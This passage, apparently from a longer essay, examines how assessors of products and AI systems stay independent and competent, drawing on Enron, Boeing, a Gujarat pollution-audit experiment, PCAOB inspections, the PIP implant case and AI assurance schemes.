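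The Boeing 737 MAX involved a different failure of independence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf, because they know the aircraft well and the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine everything itself. Boeing paid these employees' salaries and managed their careers. A fault in a single sensor could cause the 737 MAX's new flight control software to push the nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

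A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, and that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

Andersen, Enron's auditor, was a separate firm with a strong reason to please its client. Congress responded to Enron partly by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. A similar ban would have made no difference at Boeing, because the FAA's representatives there were Boeing employees and weren't selling it advice.

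Embedded AI evaluators work inside a developer, with roughly an employee's access, but for an outside organisation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the arrangement in September 2026 as a way to verify that companies were slowing down. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes two sceptics. The lawyer Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, expects evaluators with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks to become friends with the staff, which would make criticism harder.

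Keeping evaluators out of the developer's building could help them stay independent of its staff, but they would lose most of the access that makes their work worthwhile. Chiodo says that auditors need access to people more than to documents. It might be better to rotate the on-site evaluators every few months and have colleagues who have never met the developer's staff decide the final report's conclusions.

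### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on having the audited company pay its auditor comes from an experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Plants of the kind studied hire a private auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. The High Court, which set up the system, tried to protect the auditors' independence. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, each of its teams could audit at most 15 plants a year, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

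These rules hadn't worked. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so auditors were presumably inventing some of the readings. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up, but lost.

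Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants that required this kind of audit in two industrial regions and randomly assigned 233 to the new system. The others kept hiring auditors as before.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | the plant chose | the researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | the plant paid a price it had negotiated | a central pool paid a fixed fee, enough for proper measurements and a modest profit |
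| Back-checks | very little oversight | an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | none | in the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how well they had matched the back-checks |

For a back-check, technicians arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew there was a one-in-five chance of a back-check but not which readings it would cover. Towards the end, the researchers also ordered back-checks at a sample of plants under the existing system to compare the two systems.

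Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a plant that seemed to comply by a wide margin would attract more attention from the regulator. Under the new system, the share of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem was not just a few dishonest firms.

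The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, a drop of this size would make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of plants. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment and the central pool stopped plants from dismissing auditors for unwelcome readings. The back-checks made cheating easier to detect, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus itself helped. A government that copied only the central pool couldn't count on the same results.

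The researchers also raised the money for the pool themselves, so the plants in the new system didn't pay for their audits. A permanent scheme would have to charge them, and they might object.

In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a companion report for policymakers, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe doubling the number of government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps between an inspection and an actual penalty. More checking may achieve little if the people being checked don't expect anything to come of it.

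### What would be harder with AI

Random assignment works best when many assessors are suitable. Gujarat could specify the degrees that members of an audit team needed, and most qualified teams could measure most chimneys. Krywko reports Chiodo's view that an AI audit team needs expertise matching the development team's, role for role, and that few people have it. If only three firms can competently audit a frontier developer, and one has a conflict of interest, choosing randomly between the other two is a weak safeguard.

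A small market also makes each client more valuable to the assessor. A Gujarat team with a full list of 15 plants lost about 7% of its work if one plant left, while an evaluator with six equally large developers as clients would lose 17% if one left. Even a non-profit that charges no fee depends on the developers, because they can refuse it access next time.

Back-checks would be harder still, because no instrument can check medical advice the way a second technician's meter can check a chimney reading. The hospital could get some of the benefit by having the assessor keep a frozen copy of the agent and all the test messages, so that a second firm could rerun a random fifth of them. If the first firm found 12 failures in 1,000 messages and the second found 19 in a similar thousand, the difference could easily be chance. If the second found 60, the first firm would need to explain the difference.

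This method works for failures that both firms can recognise, such as showing the wrong patient's record. It is much less useful for checking a judgement that a frontier model couldn't help someone build a weapon. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a second team would encourage both teams to give the conventional answer, and paying for each fault found would produce long lists of trivial faults. Planting a known fault in a copy of the system, as the hospital could do to check its penetration testers, is more like Gujarat's meter because somebody knows the right answer.

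### Who else could choose or pay

Anthropic is paying for its own embedded evaluation but acknowledges that this is not ideal. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that a team led by Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would attack its models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that the money ought to come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet.

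Stanciuc also notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture earns roughly $70 billion a year, so even if it received Anthropic's entire billion, that would be only about 0.3% of its revenue. But Enron was also a small client for Andersen as a whole. The Faculty managers who run the contract and the many Accenture teams that rely on Claude may have more at stake than the company as a whole.

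A company can pay for an assessment without choosing the assessor. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can appoint an outside expert to review a bank and require the bank to pay. This stops the company from shopping around for a lenient assessor, but the regulator needs to know which experts are good. A regulator that wants to avoid trouble may also prefer an assessor who rarely finds problems.

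Pooled fees would be simpler to organise for frontier AI than for Gujarat's factories, because there are only a few developers and they are rich. Each could pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing, and the fund would hire the evaluators. The developers would need to have no say over who ran the fund, or they would collectively be choosing their own evaluators, as each does now.

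An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a good reason to want an accurate assessment. The insurers who founded the fire underwriters' bureau had this reason because they lost money when buildings burned down. But an insurer only has a stake in losses up to the policy limit. If the hospital supplier has £5 million of cover, its insurer loses no more from a £500 million disaster than from a £5 million one.

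The people who use the results could also pay. Forty hospitals could split a £40,000 assessment for £1,000 each and choose the assessor together. But a forty-first hospital might get the report without paying. American credit rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but in about 1970 they began to charge the companies they rated, probably partly because cheap photocopying let investors pass ratings around.

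Other remedies don't change how the assessor is paid. In the United States, a member of an audit team must wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client. A similar cooling-off period would suit frontier AI, where evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people, but evaluators might need to pay their staff more to accept it. Some countries also make companies change audit firms periodically. The EU generally requires listed companies to do so after ten years, with some extensions. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of America's financial regulator supported mandatory rotation after Enron, but the law that followed didn't include it. Rotation didn't prevent false reports in Gujarat, which had a three-year limit.

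Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, but it can backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave even higher figures, and the people they advised didn't discount them enough. Disclosure seems more useful when it exposes a particular act. An American public company that replaces its auditor must report any recent disagreement over the accounts, and the departing auditor must state in a letter whether it accepts the company's version. If suppliers of AI agents had to do the same, and to list any assessments they had abandoned, they would find it much harder to shop around for an assessor willing to certify them.

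### The case for letting the company pay

Letting companies choose and pay their own assessors has some advantages. The company that profits from the product pays to have it checked, so the government doesn't have to. It can hire an assessor months before launch, when faults are cheap to fix, and can look for one who understands its kind of system. An official who assigned assessors from a list might send an expert in credit scoring to examine a medical agent. Companies may also be more willing to share secrets with a firm they chose.

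Companies sometimes also want a strict assessor, because a certificate that is easy to get does little to distinguish a supplier with a sound AI agent from its competitors. This incentive is strongest when buyers can tell good assessors from bad ones, as large investors sometimes can, and weakest in a young market such as AI assurance.

The usual compromise is to let the company pay but restrict its power over the assessor. After Enron, American law made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, created a body to inspect audit firms, and required the lead partners on each audit to rotate. The hospital could write something similar into its purchase contract. The supplier would pay, but the hospital would approve the assessor and the scope of the assessment. The assessor would have a three-year contract that the supplier couldn't cancel because of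 a bad result, and wouldn't be allowed to sell the supplier any advice.

The earlier arithmetic suggests this could work, because a guaranteed contract reduces the future business that the assessor risks by being honest, and back-checking one in five of its assessments would raise the chance of discovery far above 6%. That is probably good enough for ordinary AI products. The argument for a pooled fund or an outside body to assign auditors is much stronger for frontier developers, because each is a very valuable client and a mistake could harm millions of people who had no part in choosing the auditor.

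### The White House accord

The American government has so far let AI developers choose and pay their own assessors. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls on dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive all the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

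This closely follows how large companies handle their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. But laws govern company accounts, while the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

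The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a set of deadlines that it had agreed with the same six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | set up a team of its own staff to keep watch on model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | engage an outside auditor |
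| 31 December 2026 | publish a plan and timetable for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | bring in minimum standards of its own for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is complying |

The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no date by which they must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December for a brief review of its policies, just as it could by commissioning a year of testing.

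Under the deadlines, each company will hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to check. The company might naturally ask the new auditor to help write them, which would leave the auditor assessing its own advice. In a financial audit, independent directors normally choose the auditor, but here the managers may well choose the auditor before the board committee first meets.

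Audit firms have made similar criticisms of the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. Desai's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of assessors' work.

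Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so rules that favoured accredited firms would bring it business and might shut out some of its competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the same trade, openly acknowledges this interest and argues that a credible audit market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The argument is self-interested but sound, because audits are subject to the same lemons problem that Akerlof described for used cars. In Gujarat, that problem had already led to reports being sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements.

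Developers could address most of these criticisms without waiting for a law. When a developer announces its auditor, it could also publish the scope of the audit, the fee, any other business between the two firms, the names of the people who chose the auditor, and the grounds on which it may end the contract. Outsiders would then at least know what questions to ask if the auditor left after six months.

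## Checking the assessors

Suppose the hospital has approved an assessor who does no other business with the supplier and whose contract can't be ended over a bad result. The assessor may still be bad at the job. The hospital manager can't easily tell from the report, because a careless assessor who missed a leak would write much the same thing as a careful one who found no leak.

Older regimes police their assessors in four main ways:

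| Method | How it would apply to the hospital's assessor | Established example |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | an accreditor examines the firm's procedures and staff, and watches some of its work | UKAS and the firms that certify management systems |
| Inspection | a regulator checks whether the evidence in finished assessments supports their conclusions | the PCAOB and the auditors of American public companies |
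| Licensing or registration | an official body decides who may do the work, and can strike them off | doctors and lawyers |
| Liability | a court makes the firm compensate people harmed by a bad assessment | patients' claims against the certifier of PIP breast implants |

### Accrediting the firm

Accreditation is the most developed way of checking assessors in AI, though so far it mainly covers firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. When a certifier applies, UKAS examines its procedures and the competence of its staff. It also watches the certifier's auditors audit a real client, which it calls a witnessed assessment. In September 2025, UKAS was conducting these in Britain, the United States, China and India.

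UKAS judges applicants against a general standard for management system certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and a newer one for AI, ISO/IEC 42006. BSI published the AI standard in July 2025 and presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers (BSI, 2025). NABCB, India's national accreditor, reproduces many of the requirements in a form that applicants must fill in, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

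Each auditor needs a university-level education, at least four years' practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's work related to AI. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing other management systems. The team as a whole must understand the client's kind of AI and line of business, so a team examining the hospital's supplier would need to know something about both language models and healthcare.

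The standard is stricter about independence. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits under any name, or subcontract the certification audit to another firm. Before the audit, it must ask what information the client intends to withhold. If the certifier can't do the job properly without that information, the audit can't go ahead until the client gives access, a rule many AI assessors would welcome.

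The technical requirements are less demanding, partly because few people have audited AI management systems. The leader of an audit team is supposed to have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027, three audits against the information security standard are accepted instead. An experienced security auditor can probably tell whether a supplier follows its own procedures, but may not notice that its procedure for testing medical replies is poor.

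UKAS granted its first accreditation for this work to BSI, which announced it on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025). BSI already had Dutch accreditation and added American accreditation in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). LRQA has since gained UKAS accreditation, as has ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist (2026). All three belonged to a first group of seven certifiers, and another 12 were applying in September 2025. UKAS has finished its pilot and now handles applications as ordinary business, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

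The hospital manager can look up the supplier's certifier in UKAS's online directory, which is worth the few minutes it takes. But the accreditation covers only the work that UKAS assessed. If the same firm also attacks the agent or sends it test messages, the manager can't assume that UKAS has checked how well it does this. Auditors also know when an accreditor is watching them, and presumably work more carefully then.

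### Inspecting finished audits

Inspecting an audit after it is finished can show how the auditors worked when they were not being observed. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, carries out these inspections. It inspects firms with more than 100 public company clients every year and most of the others every three years.

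The inspectors choose some of a firm's recent audits, mostly those that look risky, plus a few at random. According to the PCAOB's description of its procedures, they read the auditors' working papers on selected parts of the accounts, interview the audit team and discuss possible faults with the firm. The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to respond. The published report doesn't name the clients. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay private unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. The PCAOB (2026) expanded one report in March for this reason.

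The most closely watched figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditors gave their opinion without enough evidence to support it. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
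| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| **Big Four together** | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Smaller firms often do worse. The PCAOB expected a 2024 rate of 39% across all the firms it inspected, but 61% among small firms outside the global accounting networks. For audits of brokerage firms, the 2025 rate was 66%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

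These figures don't mean that a third or more of company accounts are wrong. Inspectors look for audits likely to have problems, so the ones they choose are probably worse than average. When an auditor skips a check, the figure it would have tested may also still be right. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. Still, the public relies on the auditor having done the work. AI assurance has fewer rules and less experienced practitioners than financial audit, so its assessors are unlikely to do much better.

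The sudden improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions the results. It calculates that luck alone would produce so large a fall at the Big Four about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The article suggests that somebody may have removed findings from the draft reports, but says this is speculation because the process is confidential. The inspectors may also have chosen easier audits.

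The same doubt will arise about any future inspectorate for AI assessors. A falling fault rate is evidence that assessors are improving only if the inspectors are as strict as before. An AI inspectorate could make its strictness easier to judge by publishing how it chose its cases and how many findings it dropped between the draft and the final report.

### Whether inspection makes audits better

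*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) used share prices to test whether inspecting auditors makes investors trust company accounts more. If a company announces unexpectedly high profits, its shares should rise more when investors believe the figures. Inspections started at different times for different auditors, so the study could compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with those whose auditors hadn't. Share prices reacted more strongly to earnings surprises after inspections began, mainly at profitable companies.

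This is evidence that investors trusted the accounts more, but it doesn't directly show that the accounts were more accurate. Two of the three researchers also held positions at the PCAOB, and none of the three claims that the benefits exceeded the costs. Research on foreign auditors comes closer to measuring audit quality. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than auditors it couldn't inspect.

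Inspectors also change what auditors do. *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (Aobdia) found that when inspectors criticised an audit, the firm put more effort into auditing that client and other clients of the same partner or office, including some whose audits inspectors had not reviewed.

But inspection works much less well if people can see it coming. Large audit firms also inspect themselves, and Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, found that partners could predict when an internal inspection would happen and which of their audits it would cover. Their teams concentrated their effort on that audit. The back-checks in Gujarat avoided this problem because they were random.

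The PCAOB inspects audits of public companies but not SOC 2 reports. Instead, another accounting firm normally reviews a sample of the work about once every three years. Congress replaced this kind of peer review with the PCAOB for public company audits because it no longer trusted accountants to police one another. A hospital that receives a SOC 2 report therefore shouldn't rely too much on the name of the accounting firm that issued it.

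AI assessors have no equivalent of the PCAOB, although inspection would suit them. Suppose an inspector asks for the file on the hospital agent and finds that the assessor ran 1,000 test messages, recorded 14 failures and reported only two, because it had reclassified the other 12 as "ambiguous". The inspector could ask why those 12 were ambiguous without having a settled theory of good medical advice. An inspectorate could therefore start work before the profession agrees on its methods, provided that assessors keep their files.

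### What TÜV Rheinland missed

Announced inspections contributed to one of Europe's worst failures of product certification. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its approval documents. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. PIP went out of business, and a court later sent its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud.

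The implants carried a CE mark. European law required PIP to have an outside certifier, called a notified body, and PIP had chosen and paid TÜV Rheinland, a large German firm. TÜV Rheinland had to approve PIP's quality system, examine the design documents for the implants and return periodically to check that PIP was following the system. The rules also allowed it to make surprise visits and test products, but didn't require it to.

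Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit. It never tested an implant or looked at PIP's business records. Employees hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. Comparing how much approved gel PIP had bought with how many implants it had sold would have shown that something was wrong. As at Wirecard, the certifier relied on documents from a company that was lying to it.

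PIP had no money left to compensate anyone, so thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland, which maintained that it was also a victim of the fraud. The courts disagreed about whether it was liable:

| Year | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | commercial court in Toulon | TÜV Rheinland is liable |
| 2015 | appeal court in Aix-en-Provence | it is not liable |
| 2017 | Court of Justice of the European Union | certifiers have no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but must act on signs of a problem |
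| 2017 | Germany's Federal Court of Justice | it owes nothing to the patient who brought this case |
| 2018 | France's Court of Cassation | the 2015 ruling was wrong, and another court must decide again |
| 2020 | Germany's Federal Court of Justice | in principle, patients can claim damages from a negligent certifier |
| 2021 | appeal court in Paris | TÜV Rheinland was negligent and is liable |

The European ruling left each country to decide under its own law when a careless certifier must pay damages. As a result, women with the same implants could win their cases in France but lose them in Germany, and some waited more than ten years for a decision.

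Liability gives assessors a reason to be careful, especially when the company they certified can no longer pay. But a court needs to know what a competent assessor would have done. TÜV Rheinland could argue that it carried out every check the rules required. The hospital's assessor would have a stronger defence if its tests missed a dangerous reply, because there are hardly any rules on how many medical messages to test or who should mark the answers.

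An assessor also can't pay out more than its assets and insurance. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent arrangement in proportion to their clients' turnover. This is sensible for ordinary suppliers, but no small evaluator could buy enough cover for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. If courts could hold the evaluator responsible for the whole loss, it would probably stop assessing frontier models or qualify its reports so heavily that nobody could rely on them. It would be more practical to make the assessor liable for skipping work it had promised to do, up to a limit set in advance.

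The European Union's newer law on medical devices also changed the inspection rules, requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. These checks will probably protect patients better than the lawsuits did. An AI assessor could similarly ask, without warning, for the previous night's logs from the live agent.

### Why Britain is starting with the profession

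In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: encouraging professional certification or registration for the people who do the work, certification of the processes they use, or accreditation of their firms. It decided to begin with professional certification or registration.

Its main reason was that the other two, accreditation and process certification, need more mature standards. An accreditor has to assess firms against a standard, and existing standards cover only a small part of what AI assurance firms sell. The services also vary so much that it would be hard to write one set of requirements for all of them. Small firms might also be unable to afford process certification.

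A shortage of skilled people was already holding the industry back. The Alan Turing Institute found in research with the government that AI auditors need to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Firms mostly train them in-house, because courses are expensive or of little practical use. Some qualifications are meant to show competence in AI assurance, but UKAS had accredited none of the organisations that issue them. If a job applicant shows the hospital's assessor such a certificate, the assessor, much like the hospital manager, can't easily tell whether to trust it.

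The government's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards of competence and conduct for people who work in cyber security. The council also divides the field into specialisms, because a good penetration tester may know little about designing secure networks. AI assurance has similar divisions, since a person who can interview nurses about a booking system can't necessarily inspect a model's activations. The government suggests auditing as a first specialism because it is relatively mature.

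In June 2026, the government set up a consortium to do the groundwork for an initial period of one year. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and the members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the first year should produce:

- a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires
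- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering practitioners
- a statement of the information that assessors need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on working with other countries
- recommendations on how the profession should grow and gain formal recognition.

Most of this work is still to come. The trade association techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group. Its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the code, the skills framework and the work on information as building blocks for a later certification scheme.

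One advantage of a professional register over accreditation is that penalties follow the person. If a firm loses its accreditation, its staff can carry on working at another firm, but an assessor who has been struck off keeps that record wherever they go. However, someone has to discover the bad work first. In Gujarat, the threat of losing their certification didn't stop auditors from filing false reports. The consortium's planned outputs don't include a system for inspecting finished assessments. It could add one fairly cheaply by having experienced members review a few randomly chosen files from each registered assessor every year.

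### Registers in California and a study in Virginia

American states are moving towards legal controls on who may audit AI. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, describes two Californian measures from 2026 that work together. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the law's name for outside assessors. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit.

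Virginia's HB 797 is more cautious. It tells the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the subject and recommend legislation for licensing these organisations. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. Illinois already requires frontier developers to have independent audits every year, which makes it more urgent to decide who counts as an auditor.

In the simplest kind of register, an auditor gives its name, owners and services, and the state can remove it for misconduct. A licence normally requires the applicant to prove its competence first. Banning unregistered auditors makes registration compulsory, but doesn't by itself make registered auditors competent. Buyers may not notice the difference, and may be impressed by "registered with the State of California" on a supplier's website. If the state hasn't tested the auditors' competence, it should say so plainly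 on the register.

A compulsory register also needs a careful definition of an audit. If the definition is too wide, a university researcher who tests a chatbot without being asked could need the state's permission, but a firm could avoid a narrow one by calling its audits "reviews". ISO/IEC 42006 addresses this kind of relabelling by forbidding certifiers to rename an internal audit as an inspection or assessment.

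### Whether it is too early for licences

Critics of early licensing worry that it would protect large firms from competition. Suppose a licence costs £50,000 a year in insurance, training and paperwork. A firm that does 500 assessments a year can cover this by adding £100 to the price of each, while a specialist that does ten has to add £5,000. The specialist may be the only one that knows how to look for sandbagging.

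Large firms can also afford to help write the rules. BSI convened British experts who worked on ISO/IEC 42006, became the first certifier that UKAS accredited for AI management systems, and now sits on the consortium designing the profession. This isn't improper, since such rules should involve people who know the work, but a two-person firm that specialises in attacking chatbots has probably had less influence.

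The PCAOB's figures complicate the argument, because the largest firms have the lowest fault rates. In a mature trade, large firms can afford training, specialists and internal checks. But their size can also weaken the regulator. Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, which now audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value. A regulator would hesitate to take away any of their licences, because their clients would have few alternatives. The same could easily happen in frontier AI if only three firms qualified.

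The risk of entrenching weak methods seems more serious. The Center for Democracy and Technology observes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still "notoriously difficult". A licensing exam written this year would probably test candidates on methods that researchers are already replacing. Firms that had paid to train their staff in those methods would then have a reason to oppose changing them. The UK government had a similar concern when it wrote that creating a regulated body and professional standard immediately may be premature.

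An open market for AI audits suffers from the lemons problem, in which buyers can't easily tell careful audits from careless ones, so careful firms struggle to charge enough to cover their extra work. Waiting until the science is settled could take a long time, and those firms might go out of business before then.

California could avoid most of these problems by using its register mainly to make auditors accountable. It could require them to disclose their commercial interests, keep their test files for several years and let an inspector examine a random sample. These duties cost a small firm relatively little and don't require a particular method. The inspectors would also learn which methods work, something nobody designing a licence today can know with much confidence.

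Full licences make more sense for narrow tasks where competence is easy to test. An examiner could give candidates a copy of the hospital agent with five planted leaks and license those who find at least four. Nobody has a set of correct answers for marking a judgement that a frontier model is safe to release, so the public would learn little from a licence except that the assessor had met the entry requirements.

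## Publishing the result as a report or a mark

The hospital's assessor has finished with a file of several hundred pages. The hospital manager will read perhaps ten of them, the supplier wants something for its website, and a patient who gets a message from the agent has a few seconds to decide whether to trust it. The assessor has to leave most of the file out of what it publishes, and what it leaves out affects what people believe about the agent.

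### Who can read each form of result

| Form | Who can read it | What they learn | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement | the controls, the accountants' tests and any that failed | anything outside the scope the company chose |
| Auditor's published opinion | anyone | whether the accounts give a fair picture, and any serious reservations | most of the tests, and errors that managers corrected before publication |
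| Pass certificate | anyone the holder shows it to | the standard, the scope and the expiry date | how narrowly the holder passed |
| Graded label | anyone shopping for the product | where the product comes on a short scale | the evidence behind the grade |
| Mark on a product | anyone who sees the product | that somebody approved something | nearly everything else, often including the scope |

A company that wants to publish the result of a SOC 2 examination can ask the accountants for a SOC 3 report, which gives their opinion but leaves out their tests and the test results. If the supplier's website links to a SOC 3 report, the hospital should ask for the SOC 2 report.

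A pass certificate doesn't show how far a product exceeded the standard. If the limit is one missed urgent message in 100, an agent that misses one in 110 gets the same certificate as an agent that misses one in 5,000, so the better supplier has little commercial reason to keep improving. A graded label restores some of that incentive, but only if buyers understand what the grades measure.

Marks are the easiest form to misread. The standard for management system certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, bars certified companies from putting the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging. An AI agent has no packaging, but if the supplier puts its ISO/IEC 42001 badge in the corner of the chat window, patients will assume that somebody has checked the agent, when the certificate covers only the supplier's management system.

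### The TRUSTe privacy seal

In the early 2000s, TRUSTe issued the web's best-known privacy seal, which Microsoft and eBay displayed. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each sign-up form a different email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman compared these ratings with TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million of the most popular sites:

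| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The result held when Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and the type of its web address. Complex sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The difference was smaller but still statistically significant.

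The membership also seems to have worsened over time. None of the 28 sites that held the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 that held it in January 2006. (This figure is below 5.4% because it includes members outside the sample of popular sites.) Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s and had to judge the early members by how they behaved later, so the trend is less certain than the main result.

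BBBOnLine, which issued a competing seal, checked applicants in more detail. Only three of the 287 sites in the sample with its seal were untrustworthy. Edelman takes this as a sign that stricter certification works, but the difference from other sites is not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate is that those with the seal were more likely to be untrustworthy.

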